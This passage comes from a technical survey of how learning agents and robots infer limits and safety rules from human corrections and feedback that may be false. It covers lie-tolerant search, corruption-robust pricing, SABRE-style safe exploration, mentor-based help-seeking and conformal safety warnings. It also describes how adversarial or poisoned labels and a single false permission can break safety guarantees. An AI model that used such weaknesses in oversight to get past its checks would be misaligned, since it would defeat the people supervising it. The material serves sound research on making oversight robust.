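| Accurate | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| With random noise | 91% | 94% | 34% |
| 45° off in direction | 88% | 96% | 30% |
| A small step in the right direction | 93% | 0% | 2% |

The zero in the last row occurs because a ball around a small step towards the right action doesn't reach the right action itself, which breaks the method's assumption. Every correction then excludes the right action, and the robot fails at all four tasks. A cone can also exclude the right direction if it is too narrow. With corrections 45° off, success on one task fell once the cone was narrower than 90°, because the right direction could then lie outside it. Making the cone wider than 120° also reduced success when corrections were accurate, because each correction then ruled out too little.

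These tests cover imprecise corrections more than dishonest ones. A correction that is 45° off still moves the robot partly the right way, and Li and colleagues limit direction errors to less than 90°. They don't test an overseer who deliberately pushes the robot the wrong way.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The method assumes that the corrected motion is better than the robot's planned motion, though not necessarily ideal. It also learns from when the person stepped in, assuming that the robot's behaviour had seemed steadily worse to them until then. Using timing alone, it could predict when someone would intervene to within about a second on average. Comparing the corrected and planned motions was more useful than timing for inferring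 what the person wanted the robot to do.

Wang and Fitzgerald allow for mistaken corrections with one noise setting for everyone. Their best way of comparing motions divides each correction into 30 points in time and treats each point as a separate comparison. One mistaken intervention can therefore add up to 30 false comparisons, which the formula counts as independent evidence. Such mistakes are likely, since they also note that people's interventions don't always match the robot's actual failures. They test how well the learned values predict goals and interventions, but don't yet use the values to control a robot.

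A learner can infer the wrong rule even from an accurate and sincere correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of someone who pulls a robot arm away from a laptop. The same pull also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have intended any of these effects. The purchasing example did not have this ambiguity, because each correction named a single kind of purchase.

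Ngui and colleagues tried to teach simulated robots to avoid a laptop that had a harmless cup beside it. When they corrected the arm's motion, none of their models could learn that only the laptop mattered. They then kept the motion fixed and moved the laptop, so that nothing else could explain the correction. One of the models then learned roughly the right rule. They generated all these corrections themselves and have not yet studied how ordinary users would choose between moving the robot and moving the objects around it.

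## What can a learner do when it does not know how many signals are false?

Most of the guarantees so far require a known limit on how many signals are false. If an agent knows the overseer will give at most three false answers, it can establish that the spending limit is $300 from four "allowed" answers at $300 and four "too far" answers at $301, because at least one answer of each kind must be true. An agent that doesn't know how many answers may be false can't be certain even after a thousand of each kind, because the spending limit could be $200 and all thousand "allowed" answers could be false.

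The agent needs either a way to recognise when its guess at the number of false signals is right, or a goal that doesn't require certainty. Starting with a low guess and raising it when the answers contradict each other isn't enough, because a lie may never produce a contradiction, as the opening example showed.

### Searching for something the agent will recognise

Someone searching a large register for a file recognizes the right one on opening it. *Robust and adaptive search* (Disser and Kratsch, 2018) gives methods for this kind of search that don't use the number of lies. For the spending limit, the equivalent would be an overseer who answers "too low", "too high" or "exactly", where the first two answers may be false but "exactly" is always true.

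The agent bisects as usual, but before each step it asks again about the last level where it turned the other way. If the latest answer sends it down, for example, it repeats the question that last sent it up. These two levels are the ends of the range it is about to enter, so if both answers are true, the limit lies between them. If the repeated answer contradicts the earlier one, the agent backs up a step and checks again. If it has only turned one way so far, it has nothing to check, but a liar must then lie again at every step to keep it on a wrong path.

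Suppose the limit is $300 and the overseer falsely answers "too low" to the agent's first question, which is about $512. The agent asks about $768, is told "too high", and asks about $512 again before going further. This time the answer is "too high", so the agent returns to $512 and starts over. The false answer has wasted three questions. If the remaining answers are true, the agent reaches $300 on its 17th question.

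The search takes at most 2 log *n* + 4*k* questions, where *k* is the number of lies the overseer actually tells. To prove this, Disser and Kratsch track a quantity equal to twice the number of steps between the current level and the right one, plus four times the number of remaining lies. Two true answers bring the agent one step closer, which lowers the quantity by 2. A lie can take the agent one step further away, which adds 2, but it also uses up one lie, which subtracts 4. The quantity falls by at least one per question on average and can't go below zero, so the search must end.

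Checking before every step doubles the number of questions the agent needs when every answer is true. A second version checks less often. At a turning point, it counts how many more answers favour one direction than the other, and lets the agent go about *c* steps beyond that point for each extra answer. If the surplus disappears, the agent jumps back to the turning point. This version needs at most (1 + 1/*c*) log *n* + (2*c* + 2)*k* questions. The table compares the guarantees for 1,024 levels with the earlier guarantee for threshold questions when the agent knows *k*.

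| Lies actually told | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 10 | *k* known, no "exactly" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 24 | 22 | 33 | 15 |
| 3 | 32 | 42 | 77 | 24 |
| 10 | 60 | 112 | 231 | 51 |

The designer no longer has to state how many lies there will be, but must still guess whether there will be many or few when choosing *c*. Disser and Kratsch prove that any search that works down the tree of ranges one level at a time faces some such trade-off. On a long enough scale, no such search can guarantee log *n* questions plus a constant number per lie. Their adversary gives a suspicious answer every few levels and decides later whether it was a lie. If the agent checks the answer, it turns out to be true and the check was wasted. If the agent carries on, the answer turns out to be false, and the agent must go back and search the other branch.

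The same bounds hold for persistent errors if *k* is the number of levels about which the overseer is permanently wrong. Instead of repeating a question, the agent asks about the nearest level it hasn't tried. As long as the overseer hasn't answered "exactly", the levels the agent has passed over all lie on the same side of the limit, so the true answer for the new level is the same as for the original one.

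All of this depends on the "exactly" answer. An overseer who sincerely believes that the limit is $512 will say "exactly" at $512, and the agent will stop there. If the overseer could answer only "allowed" or "too far", the agent would never stop. Disser and Kratsch point out a similar problem when the item may be missing from the list. An agent that doesn't know *k* can't conclude that the item is missing, because the overseer may still be lying, but an agent that knows *k* can work out the longest possible successful search and give up after that.

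### Counting losses instead of demanding certainty

A seller looking for the highest price that buyers will accept is never told that a price is exactly right. In the simplest version of this problem, every buyer has the same fixed limit between 0 and 1 and buys only if the price is at or below it. In up to *C* rounds, the seller receives a false report of whether a sale took place, so *C* plays the same role here as *k* did. For an agent with an overseer, a sale corresponds to "allowed" and a refusal to "too far".

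The seller never has to announce the limit. It aims to keep its *regret* low, meaning the revenue it loses over *T* rounds compared with a seller who knew the limit from the start. A seller that doesn't know *C* can therefore keep doubting its conclusion about the limit forever, provided that acting on those doubts loses little revenue.

False reports make some loss unavoidable, even if the seller knows *C*. Kalupahana and colleagues compare a buyer whose limit is 1/3 with one whose limit is 2/3. For the first *C* rounds, an adversary can make the second buyer's reports identical to the first's. In each of these rounds, a price of 1/3 or less loses at least 1/3 per round with the second buyer, and any higher price loses 1/3 per round with the first. Any deterministic seller therefore loses at least *C*/6 with one of them.

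When all reports are true, a seller can keep its regret to order log log *T*, which grows even more slowly than the regret of bisection. *Robust Contextual Pricing* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no deterministic method can keep the total to order *C* + log log *T* when *C* reports are false. A seller who could do this could also solve a harder problem, finding the most valuable of *C* + 1 different items, by always offering the item that might still be worth most. Each of the *C* inferior items can then fail to sell at most once at a price below the best item's value. A method designed for a single item would treat those failures as up to *C* false refusals, so its regret bound would carry over to the problem with many items. An earlier lower bound for that problem rules this out.

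Their own method runs *C* + 1 copies of an ordinary pricing algorithm and posts the highest price that any copy proposes. After a refusal, only the copy that proposed the price learns from the report. After a sale, one copy picked at random learns from it. At most *C* reports are false and each report reaches only one copy, so at least one copy never receives a false report. The other copies can't lose much revenue, because a sale at the highest price earns at least as much as the sound copy's price would have, and a copy that causes too many refusals drops out. The regret is of order *C* log log *T* when *C* is positive.

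When the seller doesn't know *C*, Gupta and colleagues give each copy a different chance of learning from a sale, each half the previous one. A copy whose chance is below 1/*C* will probably learn from none of the false reports. The seller needs to know only an upper limit *U* on *C*, which can be as large as *T*, and runs about log *U* copies. For a fixed level of reliability, the regret is of order (*C* + log *U*) log log *T*.

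In both bounds, the number of lies multiplies a term that grows with *T*. Gupta and colleagues could replace this product with a sum only for what they call a cautious buyer, who sometimes refuses a price below the limit but never accepts one above it, so that every false report is a false alarm. The seller imagines *C* + 1 separate buyers and looks for the one with the highest limit. False refusals can make some of these buyers' limits look too low, but at least one buyer is unaffected. The search takes order *C* + log *T* rounds. Gupta and colleagues left open whether a seller could do as well when errors go in both directions.

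### Checks that become rarer

Kalupahana and colleagues showed that a learner can search for a limit without knowing how many signals are false. Their seller halves the range of possible limits until the range is no wider than 1/*T*. Before each halving, it posts the prices at both ends of the current range. If the limit lies in that range, the lower price should sell and the upper one shouldn't. If either report contradicts this, the seller backtracks to the previous, wider range. Otherwise it posts the middle price and moves to the half the report indicates.

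The ranges form a tree, with the full range at the root and the narrowest ranges as leaves. The seller's distance from the limit is the number of edges between its current range and the leaf that contains the limit. If all the reports in a step are true, this distance falls by one, because the seller moves to the correct half of a range that contains the limit and backtracks from a range that doesn't. A step with a false report increases the distance by at most one. The distance starts at log *T*, so during the halving phase the steps with only true reports can outnumber those with false reports by at most log *T*, apart from any steps needed to return after the seller has wrongly left the correct leaf.

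The seller doesn't need *C* until it reaches a leaf and has to decide whether to stay. If it knows *C*, it keeps checking both ends. A wrong leaf can pass a check only if at least one report is false, so a leaf that passes *C* + 1 checks must be the right one. The seller then posts the lower end in every remaining round and loses at most 1/*T* per round. The regret is at most 5 log *T* + 19*C* + 3. The weighted search of Rivest and colleagues gives the same order when *C* is known, so the main advantage of the new design is that it also works when *C* is unknown.

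Without *C*, no number of passed checks is conclusive, and the checks at the upper end are expensive. On the correct leaf, posting the upper price loses a sale. But if the leaf is too low, the lower price sells every time and reveals nothing, so only the upper price can expose the mistake. (A leaf that is too high gives itself away, since even its lower price is refused.)

The seller deals with this by testing the upper price less and less often. It works in blocks of two rounds. It posts the lower price in the first round of each block, and in the second it posts the upper price with probability

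4 ln(*T*/δ) / *s*

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. Here δ is the permitted chance of failure and *s* is a counter that rises by one with each block. With a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the seller tests the upper price in each of the first 73 blocks, in about one block in ten by block 740, and in one in a hundred by block 7,400. If it stays on the leaf throughout, it makes about 720 tests in total. If a test produces a sale, the seller backtracks and lowers the counter, so it will test this leaf more often if it returns.

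A leaf that has survived many tests is either correct or sustained by many false reports. In the first case, further tests are wasted, and in the second, the seller can spread the extra losses over the many lies. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) had already checked past reports with prices that the seller expects buyers to refuse, but at a fixed average frequency. With one test every τ rounds, the tests add order *T*/τ to the total loss and each lie can add order τ, so reducing one term increases the other, a trade-off that a falling frequency avoids.

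The regret is of order *C* + (log *T*)² with high probability. With a million rounds and ten false reports, the upper bound on regret is about 290 for a seller who knows *C*. For one who doesn't, it is about 11,600, and it holds with 99 per cent probability. Both figures come from proofs whose constants were not optimised. At a million rounds log log *T* is only about 4.3, so the constants matter more than whether *C* multiplies it, and the new bounds don't show a large practical gain over the older ones.

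This result is less applicable to an agent with a human overseer because it assumes that the adversary decides whether to attack a round before the seller draws the price at random. That assumption fits an attacker who intercepts some of the messages without knowing what is in them, but an overseer reads a question before answering it. An adversary who could see the prices would need to send false reports only in the rounds with an upper price, so about 720 false reports would keep the seller on a leaf that was too low for the whole million rounds. If that leaf was far below the limit, the loss would exceed the guarantee.

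### The price of not knowing

Kalupahana and colleagues left open whether the log² *T* term is necessary. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) shows that it is when the seller doesn't know *C* and the guarantee must hold with probability at least 1 − 1/*T* for every *C*. Under those conditions, no method, even a randomized one, can keep its regret to order *C* plus a term that grows more slowly than log² *T*.

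Their proof considers a seller who faces a limit of 1/2 and receives only true reports. Every price above 1/2 loses a sale, so a seller with very low regret can't post many such prices. Castiglioni and Stradi divide the rounds into a number of stretches proportional to log *T*, each several times longer than the one before. If the seller makes too few tests overall, then in at least one stretch it is likely to make only a small multiple of log *T* tests.

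The adversary can exploit that stretch when the limit is really 1. It falsifies the reports in all *s* rounds before the stretch, so that the limit appears to be 1/2, and then attacks another *s* rounds picked at random within the stretch. The stretch contains so few tests that the random rounds include all of them with probability at least 1/√*T*. When they do, the seller sees exactly what it would have seen with a limit of 1/2, so it keeps posting low prices and loses at least 1/2 each time, for long enough to break the guarantee. With a million rounds, the chance of this is at least one in a thousand, while the guarantee allows a one in a million chance of failure.

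To be that reliable, the seller has to keep testing at order log *T* prices in each of order log *T* stretches. A seller who knows *C* can stop testing and loses only order log *T*. The theorem doesn't cover a seller who accepts, say, 99 per cent reliability however long the horizon, so such a seller might need fewer tests.

### Limits that depend on the purchase

A single limit rarely fits all purchases. A user may allow more for an urgent repair than for a gift, and more from a familiar supplier. In *contextual search*, each case comes with a list of *d* features, and the limit is a weighted sum of them. The weights are the same every time, but the agent doesn't know them. An answer about one purchase rules out all the weightings on one side of a plane, much as the answer to a threshold question rules out the levels on one side of a point.

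The standard methods keep only the weightings that fit every answer, so they are as fragile as plain bisection. The method in *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) instead protects every weighting that contradicts no more answers than the assumed maximum number of false ones, and makes a cut only when all the protected weightings are on one side of it.

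However many answers the agent collects, it may never have asked about a plane that leaves all the protected weightings on one side. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that after a number of answers proportional to *d*² times the limit on lies, some other plane does this, and they give a way to find it. If the agent doesn't know how many lies to expect, it runs several versions of the search in parallel, as in the later method of Gupta and colleagues. The regret grows in proportion to *C* and *d*³, multiplied by a power of log *T*. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also give a much simpler method based on gradient descent, with regret of order √*T* + *C* when the loss is the distance from the limit. It is easy to run, but its regret is far higher than the search's when nearly all the answers are true.

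A more error-tolerant approach is never to discard a weighting. *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates* (Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider, 2022) spreads a total weight of 1 over all the possible weightings. For each purchase, the agent asks about an amount chosen so that equal weight lies above and below a narrow window of width ε around it. After the answer, it multiplies the weight on the side the answer favours by 3/2 and on the other side by 1/2, and leaves the window unchanged. Noisy bisection would use the same factors if one answer in four were false, but the guarantee here doesn't require the overseer's error rate to be close to a quarter.

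The proof follows the weight in a small region around the correct weighting. A lie can at most halve it. A true answer about an amount at least ε away from the limit multiplies it by 3/2, and a true answer about a closer amount never reduces it. The region's weight can't exceed 1, so if *w* is its starting weight and *L* the number of true answers about amounts that were too far off,

*w* × (3/2)^*L* × (1/2)^*C* ≤ 1

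which gives *L* ≤ 1.71 × (*C* + log(1/*w*)). On the single scale of 1,024 levels, with ε equal to one level, that is about 17 badly placed questions plus 1.7 for each lie. With *d* features, the total is of order *C* + *d* log(1/ε), and the agent never needs to know *C*.

Paes Leme and colleagues explain that this bound is compatible with the one from Rivest and colleagues, although it looks better than the older bound, in which each lie adds about log log *n* questions when *k* is small. The older lower bound fixes the number of lies and lets the scale grow very long. The older results also count every question, whereas the new bound counts only those about amounts at least ε from the limit. An agent may ask any number of questions close to the limit without adding to its losses, and it never has to declare that the search is over.

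Paes Leme and colleagues also describe a version that accounts for the size of each error. Suppose the overseer's limit varies by a dollar or so from day to day. A count of false signals could treat every answer as potentially corrupted, even though the sum of these variations stays small. If the loss is the distance between the amount asked about and the limit, this version's regret is of order *d* log *T* plus that sum. It also runs in a reasonable time with many features, whereas the first version's running time grows exponentially with *d*.

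Neither version suits a seller, because both keep testing values on either side of the limit, and a price even slightly too high loses the whole sale. Castiglioni and Stradi therefore add a rule for settling on a price just below the limit. When the seller knows *C*, it sorts its past observations into separate sets and waits until every set can predict the limit for the current purchase.

In a simplified version where the seller also learns whether its price was close to the limit, 2*C* + 1 sets are enough. Each set gives a range for the limit, and the seller posts the (*C* + 1)-st highest lower end. False reports can spoil at most *C* sets, so this price is never above the limit and falls only slightly short of it. With ordinary sales reports, the seller needs more sets because it will also store some observations from prices that were not close to the limit. The regret is then of order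 *Cd* + *d*² log *T*.

Without *C*, the seller can't tell how many sets it needs. It keeps just one, throws it away whenever a report contradicts its prediction, and occasionally tests slightly higher prices. How often it tests can't depend only on how many tests it has already made, because a hundred confirmed limits for office supplies are little evidence about the limit for travel. The seller therefore tests less often only for purchases that resemble those it has priced before and for which it predicts a similar limit. This adds a term of order *d* log² *T* to the regret.

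Discarding everything learned and starting again is simpler than backtracking, but it can lead to more regret. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study a learner that watches someone choose from changing sets of options, such as picking three items from those on offer. The learner infers from each choice that the person values one item above another. If the choices imply that A is worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, at least one of them was a mistake, and the learner starts again. It doesn't need to know how many mistakes there will be, and its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. But each restart can add as much regret as learning from the beginning, so the limit grows from order *d* log *d* without mistakes to order (*C* + 1)*d* log *d* with *C* mistakes.

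## What do false signals cost when crossing the boundary does harm?

An agent that crosses a safety boundary may do harm that no later success makes up for, whereas a seller who sets too high a price loses one sale and can try again. How much harm a false signal causes then depends on whether the overseer judges an action before or after the agent takes it.

### Asking first and acting first

If the agent asks before acting, a lie does harm only if it leads the agent to act on a wrong conclusion. The agent can guard against this by asking more questions.

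If the agent learns only after acting, every test above the boundary is a violation, so bisection becomes dangerous. With a limit of $0, an agent that bisects 1,024 levels spends $512, $256, $128 and so on down to $1. It crosses the boundary ten times and overspends by $1,023 in total. If the limit is equally likely to be at any of these levels, the agent crosses it five times on average.

The cautious alternative is for the agent to spend $1, then $2, and so on, adding a dollar each time until the overseer objects. The agent crosses the boundary at most once, by a single dollar, but it may need about a thousand purchases to reach it.

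Other methods fall in between. Suppose every signal is true and the agent may cross at most *m* times in *t* acts. Its record then contains at most *m* "too far" signals. Each possible limit must produce a different record, so the agent can distinguish at most C(*t*, 0) + C(*t*, 1) + … + C(*t*, *m*) levels. This is the sum from the counting bound, with crossings in place of lies. The agent can reach this maximum by choosing levels carefully.

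| Crossings allowed | Acts needed for 1,024 levels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

Allowing the agent to cross the boundary twice instead of once shortens the search from 1,023 acts to 45. But the agent then has to raise its spending in jumps of up to $45, so its first crossing can overshoot the boundary by far more than a dollar.

### Climbing when some signals are false

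This calculation is an illustration, not a published theorem. Suppose at most *k* signals are false. The climber repeats its purchase at each level until it has received either *k* + 1 permissions, when it moves up, or *k* + 1 alarms, when it stops. Any alarm at a permitted level is false, so the climber receives at most *k* of them and never stops too early. It also never goes above the first forbidden level, because any permission there is false and it needs *k* + 1 to move up. It makes at most 2*k* + 1 purchases at that level, since it receives at most *k* false permissions before the *k* + 1 true alarms that stop it.

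With a limit of $300 and *k* = 3, the agent makes at most seven purchases at $301 and none above that. It makes at most 4 × 301 + 3 = 1,207 purchases over the whole climb, compared with 301 if it could trust every signal.

Any method that requires certainty must cross the boundary at least 2*k* + 1 times in the worst case. To rule out a limit of $301, the agent needs *k* + 1 signals that contradict it, and the only true signals that do so come from spending exactly $301. An overseer can therefore force 2*k* + 1 of these purchases by approving the first *k* and objecting to the rest. Even if the overseer is always truthful, the agent has to cross *k* + 1 times, so allowing for lies does extra harm even when there are none. An agent that asks before spending only has to ask more questions.

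The next table compares four rules for *k* = 3, with the lies placed as badly as possible.

| Permissions before moving up | Alarms before stopping | Most crossings during the search | Worst overspending | Where the agent may settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | $1 | at the limit |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | $1 | anywhere from $0 to the limit |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | $4 | from the limit to $3 above it |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | $4 | anywhere from $0 to $3 above the limit |

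An agent that stops at the first alarm crosses the boundary only once if the overseer is truthful. But one false alarm at $1 leaves it unable to spend anything. Occasional random errors are enough to stop it too early. If one signal in a hundred is wrong at random, a climber that needs one permission per level has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching $300 without a false alarm. If it needs four permissions per level, the chance is below 1 in 100,000, because each extra purchase is another chance for a false alarm.

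None of these rules helps much against a persistent error, such as a sincere belief that $301 is acceptable.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study a similar choice when harm is random. Each action has a fixed probability of doing damage, and the agent learns after each use whether damage occurred. If any chance of damage makes an action unsafe, the agent can drop an action the first time it does damage. This rule never drops a safe action, and it drops an action that does damage one time in twenty after 20 uses on average.

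If the designer tolerates damage in up to 10 per cent of an action's uses, one incident is little evidence that the action exceeds the limit. Suppose the agent must reject actions above that limit while wrongly rejecting at most 5 per cent of actions that cause damage in 5 per cent of uses or fewer. The test of Castellano and colleagues then takes roughly 145 to 180 uses, on average, to reject an action just over the limit.

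They assume that every report of damage is accurate. If half of all damage went unreported, the first rule would let the agent use each unsafe action twice as many times before dropping it. A single false report of damage would make the agent drop a safe action.

### Acting only where every remaining rule agrees

An agent can avoid all violations if it starts with behavior it knows to be safe and asks before going further. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a robot that learns to vacuum a house without rolling down the stairs. Between runs, the robot asks a person whether particular actions would be safe in situations it has already seen.

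The SABRE method keeps every candidate safety rule that fits all the labels so far, and the robot takes only actions that all the remaining rules classify as safe. The robot uses those actions to reach situations where the rules give different answers, then asks for labels there. The proof assumes that the true rule is among the candidates, that every label is correct, and that the robot starts with a safe policy, such as standing still. It also requires a learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy within any set of safe ones, and limits on how complicated the environment and the differences between rules can be.

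Under these assumptions, the robot never takes an unsafe action, even while learning. With high probability, its final policy falls short of the best safe one by at most ε. The number of labels grows only with log(1/ε), while the number of runs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. In a small simulation with 7,000 runs, the agent took no unsafe actions and needed labels for about 0.2 per cent of the situations and actions it encountered.

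A single false permission invalidates the safety argument. Suppose the rules are the 1,024 possible spending limits and the overseer makes the mistake from the opening example, allowing $512 when the limit is $300. All the remaining rules then permit every amount up to $512, so the agent treats purchases from $301 to $512 as proven safe. It never asks about them again, because it asks only about amounts on which the remaining rules disagree.

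With other kinds of rules, a false alarm can be just as dangerous. In the earlier example, exactly one of 16 kinds of purchase was forbidden. If that one is alcohol and the overseer wrongly objects to gifts, the only rule consistent with that objection is the one that forbids gifts, and it permits alcohol.

The agent can tolerate up to *k* false labels by counting the labels that contradict each rule and discarding a rule only when its count exceeds *k*, as in the search with a known number of lies. Any action that all the remaining rules permit is then safe, but the agent must ask more questions and makes slower progress. Bennett and colleagues don't analyse this version, and their bound on the number of labels doesn't cover it.

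### Staying away from the boundary

Another approach is to accept that individual judgements are noisy and keep a margin. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train a policy from yes-or-no judgements of its behaviour. They count a policy as safe if its expected safety score is above a threshold, even if some individual responses are harmful.

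Training starts from a policy known to be safe by some margin. At each step, the algorithm estimates the margin from many judgements and subtracts an allowance for statistical error. The training objective pushes the policy away from the threshold more strongly as the margin shrinks, and the step size is small enough that no update can remove more than half the margin. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy used in training stays safe, including the slightly altered policies the algorithm tries to find how to improve.

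The experiment used a language model with three billion parameters, all frozen except for a small adapter with eight adjustable values. Simulated evaluators supplied the judgements. None of the policies the method used fell below the safety threshold, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A standard method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its intermediate policies were below the threshold. The guarantee requires a great many judgements. Halving the permitted shortfall in helpfulness multiplies the leading term of the bound on that number by about 256.

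One wrong answer has little effect on an average over so many, but a consistent bias can make unsafe responses appear safe. The algorithm assumes a known formula that links a response's true safety to the chance that a person will call it safe. Suppose every response falls short of the threshold by 0.1. Under the formula used in the experiments, people call about 47.5 per cent of the responses safe. If someone changes one in ten of the "unsafe" answers to "safe", that share rises to about 52.8 per cent, and the algorithm infers that the responses clear the threshold by 0.11. More judgements with the same bias would only increase its confidence in the wrong figure.

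### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

The methods above start from behaviour that the designer knows to be safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this knowledge with a mentor who has a fixed policy and can demonstrate what to do. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts by itself or asks the mentor. The agent never learns how risky its actions were. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

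Their central assumption, *local generalization*, is that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its regret can still approach the maximum of 1. They divide the possible situations into small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking in another. There are more sections than questions, so the agent often has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough rounds catastrophe becomes almost certain.

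The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, the measure of forced mistakes from the section on corrections. The agent weights the candidate policies by how well they match the mentor's past answers, draws one according to these weights, and usually takes the action it suggests. This limits how often the agent is wrong. To limit how much harm each mistake can do, the agent first checks whether the mentor has demonstrated that action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not.

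With *n* features and *T* rounds, regret falls roughly as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, a million rounds with one feature give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten features, regret is about 0.52 and the agent asks roughly 720,000 questions, so the guarantee is weak for a run of that length.

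A false demonstration can do harm in two ways. The agent carries it out at once, so if the mentor wrongly demonstrates a forbidden purchase, the agent makes it. The agent also stores the demonstration and treats similar purchases as familiar. If the weighted policies later output one of them, the agent makes that purchase without asking the mentor. The limit on the harm from a mistake no longer applies to these purchases, because it depends on the stored action being the one the mentor's policy prescribes.

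A mentor with a consistent misunderstanding doesn't violate the theorem's assumptions, because the misunderstanding is part of the mentor's fixed policy. The theorem then guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mistaken mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions have permanent effects. For example, an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and be unable to tell which is which without help. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds with questions goes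 to zero. With ten features and a million rounds, the number of questions falls to about 530,000, again leaving out constants. This result also assumes that the mentor reports its policy truthfully and that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are.

### Setting caution by calibration

Calibration methods let the designer set an acceptable failure rate, then use past signals to work out how cautious the system must be to meet it. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, build a warning system for robots this way. A person watches trial runs and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The system stores the robot's state at each stop and, on later runs, warns when the robot's state comes too close to a stored one.

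*Conformal prediction*, a method based on ranking past cases, sets the distance within which the system gives a warning. With 25 stopped runs, the system measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour among the others. For a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, the threshold is the 21st smallest of these distances. The next unsafe state is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is too far away to trigger a warning is at most 5 in 26. This holds however the states are distributed, provided future runs come from the same conditions as the trial runs.

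In a simulated test, 52 per cent of a quadcopter's flights without the warning system ended in a collision. With the system, none of 50 did, although warnings cut many of them short. Lowering the miss rate causes more false alarms, and with only 25 examples the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 26.

The guarantee covers only the runs the person would have stopped. If the person overlooks one unsafe run in ten, and the system never warns about runs like these, it could miss up to 28 per cent of all unsafe runs when the nominal miss rate is 20 per cent. This is a much milder failure than SABRE's after a single false permission.

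An attacker who chooses which labels to falsify can do more damage than random errors. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that conformal guarantees largely withstand random label errors, but that even a few adversarial ones can break them. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) distinguishes between attacks that remove possibilities from a prediction and attacks that add them. In a warning system, these correspond to hiding dangers and raising false alarms.

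If each false label changes only one of the ranked values, the designer can allow for *k* false labels by moving *k* places up the ranking. In the example with 25 values, the designer would use the 22nd smallest instead of the 21st to allow for one false label, and the 25th to allow for four. Allowing for five would require a 26th value, so only a system that always warned could keep the guarantee. When there are many more calibration labels, such corrections have little effect, and *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* finds that allowing for a small *k* makes little difference to the results.

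*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) presents a method for selecting the recorded runs that a robot learns from. The method ranks runs by apparent safety, using comparisons of short clips, and then has 200 randomly chosen runs labelled by whether they exceeded a safety budget. A statistical test uses these labels to choose a cutoff in the ranking. The test has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe. If no cutoff passes, the method issues no certificate.

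False comparisons worsen the ranking and so make refusal more likely, but they don't invalidate the certificate, whereas false labels among the 200 labelled runs do. If 30 of those runs are above the strictest cutoff, the test passes with four "unsafe" labels among them and fails with five, so one false permission can turn a refusal into a certificate.

Haroon and Fleming did not test the effect of false signals, because they took all their labels from the benchmark's own cost function. Robots trained on the selected data stayed within the budget on 12 of 15 tasks, although the method certified the data for only four. The certificate applies to the training data and doesn't limit what the trained robot does.

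Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust caution while the agent is working. The agent compares each possible action with a default that does no harm. It subtracts a penalty from the action's value, equal to a caution level λ times the amount by which the overseers' scores for the action differ from their scores for the default. After each act, λ changes by

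η × (harm − α)

where harm is 1 or 0, α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one harmful act raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless acts cancel out one harmful act.

Above some level λ*, the penalty is so large that the agent always chooses the default. Since the default does no harm, λ can't rise more than one step past that level. Adding up all the changes since the start, when λ was λ₀, shows that the share of harmful acts after *t* acts is at most

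α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / *t*

The bound holds whatever situations the agent meets. If the overseers score a harmful action almost the same as the default, λ* is higher and the agent may do more harm before it becomes cautious enough. The long-run target stays the same.

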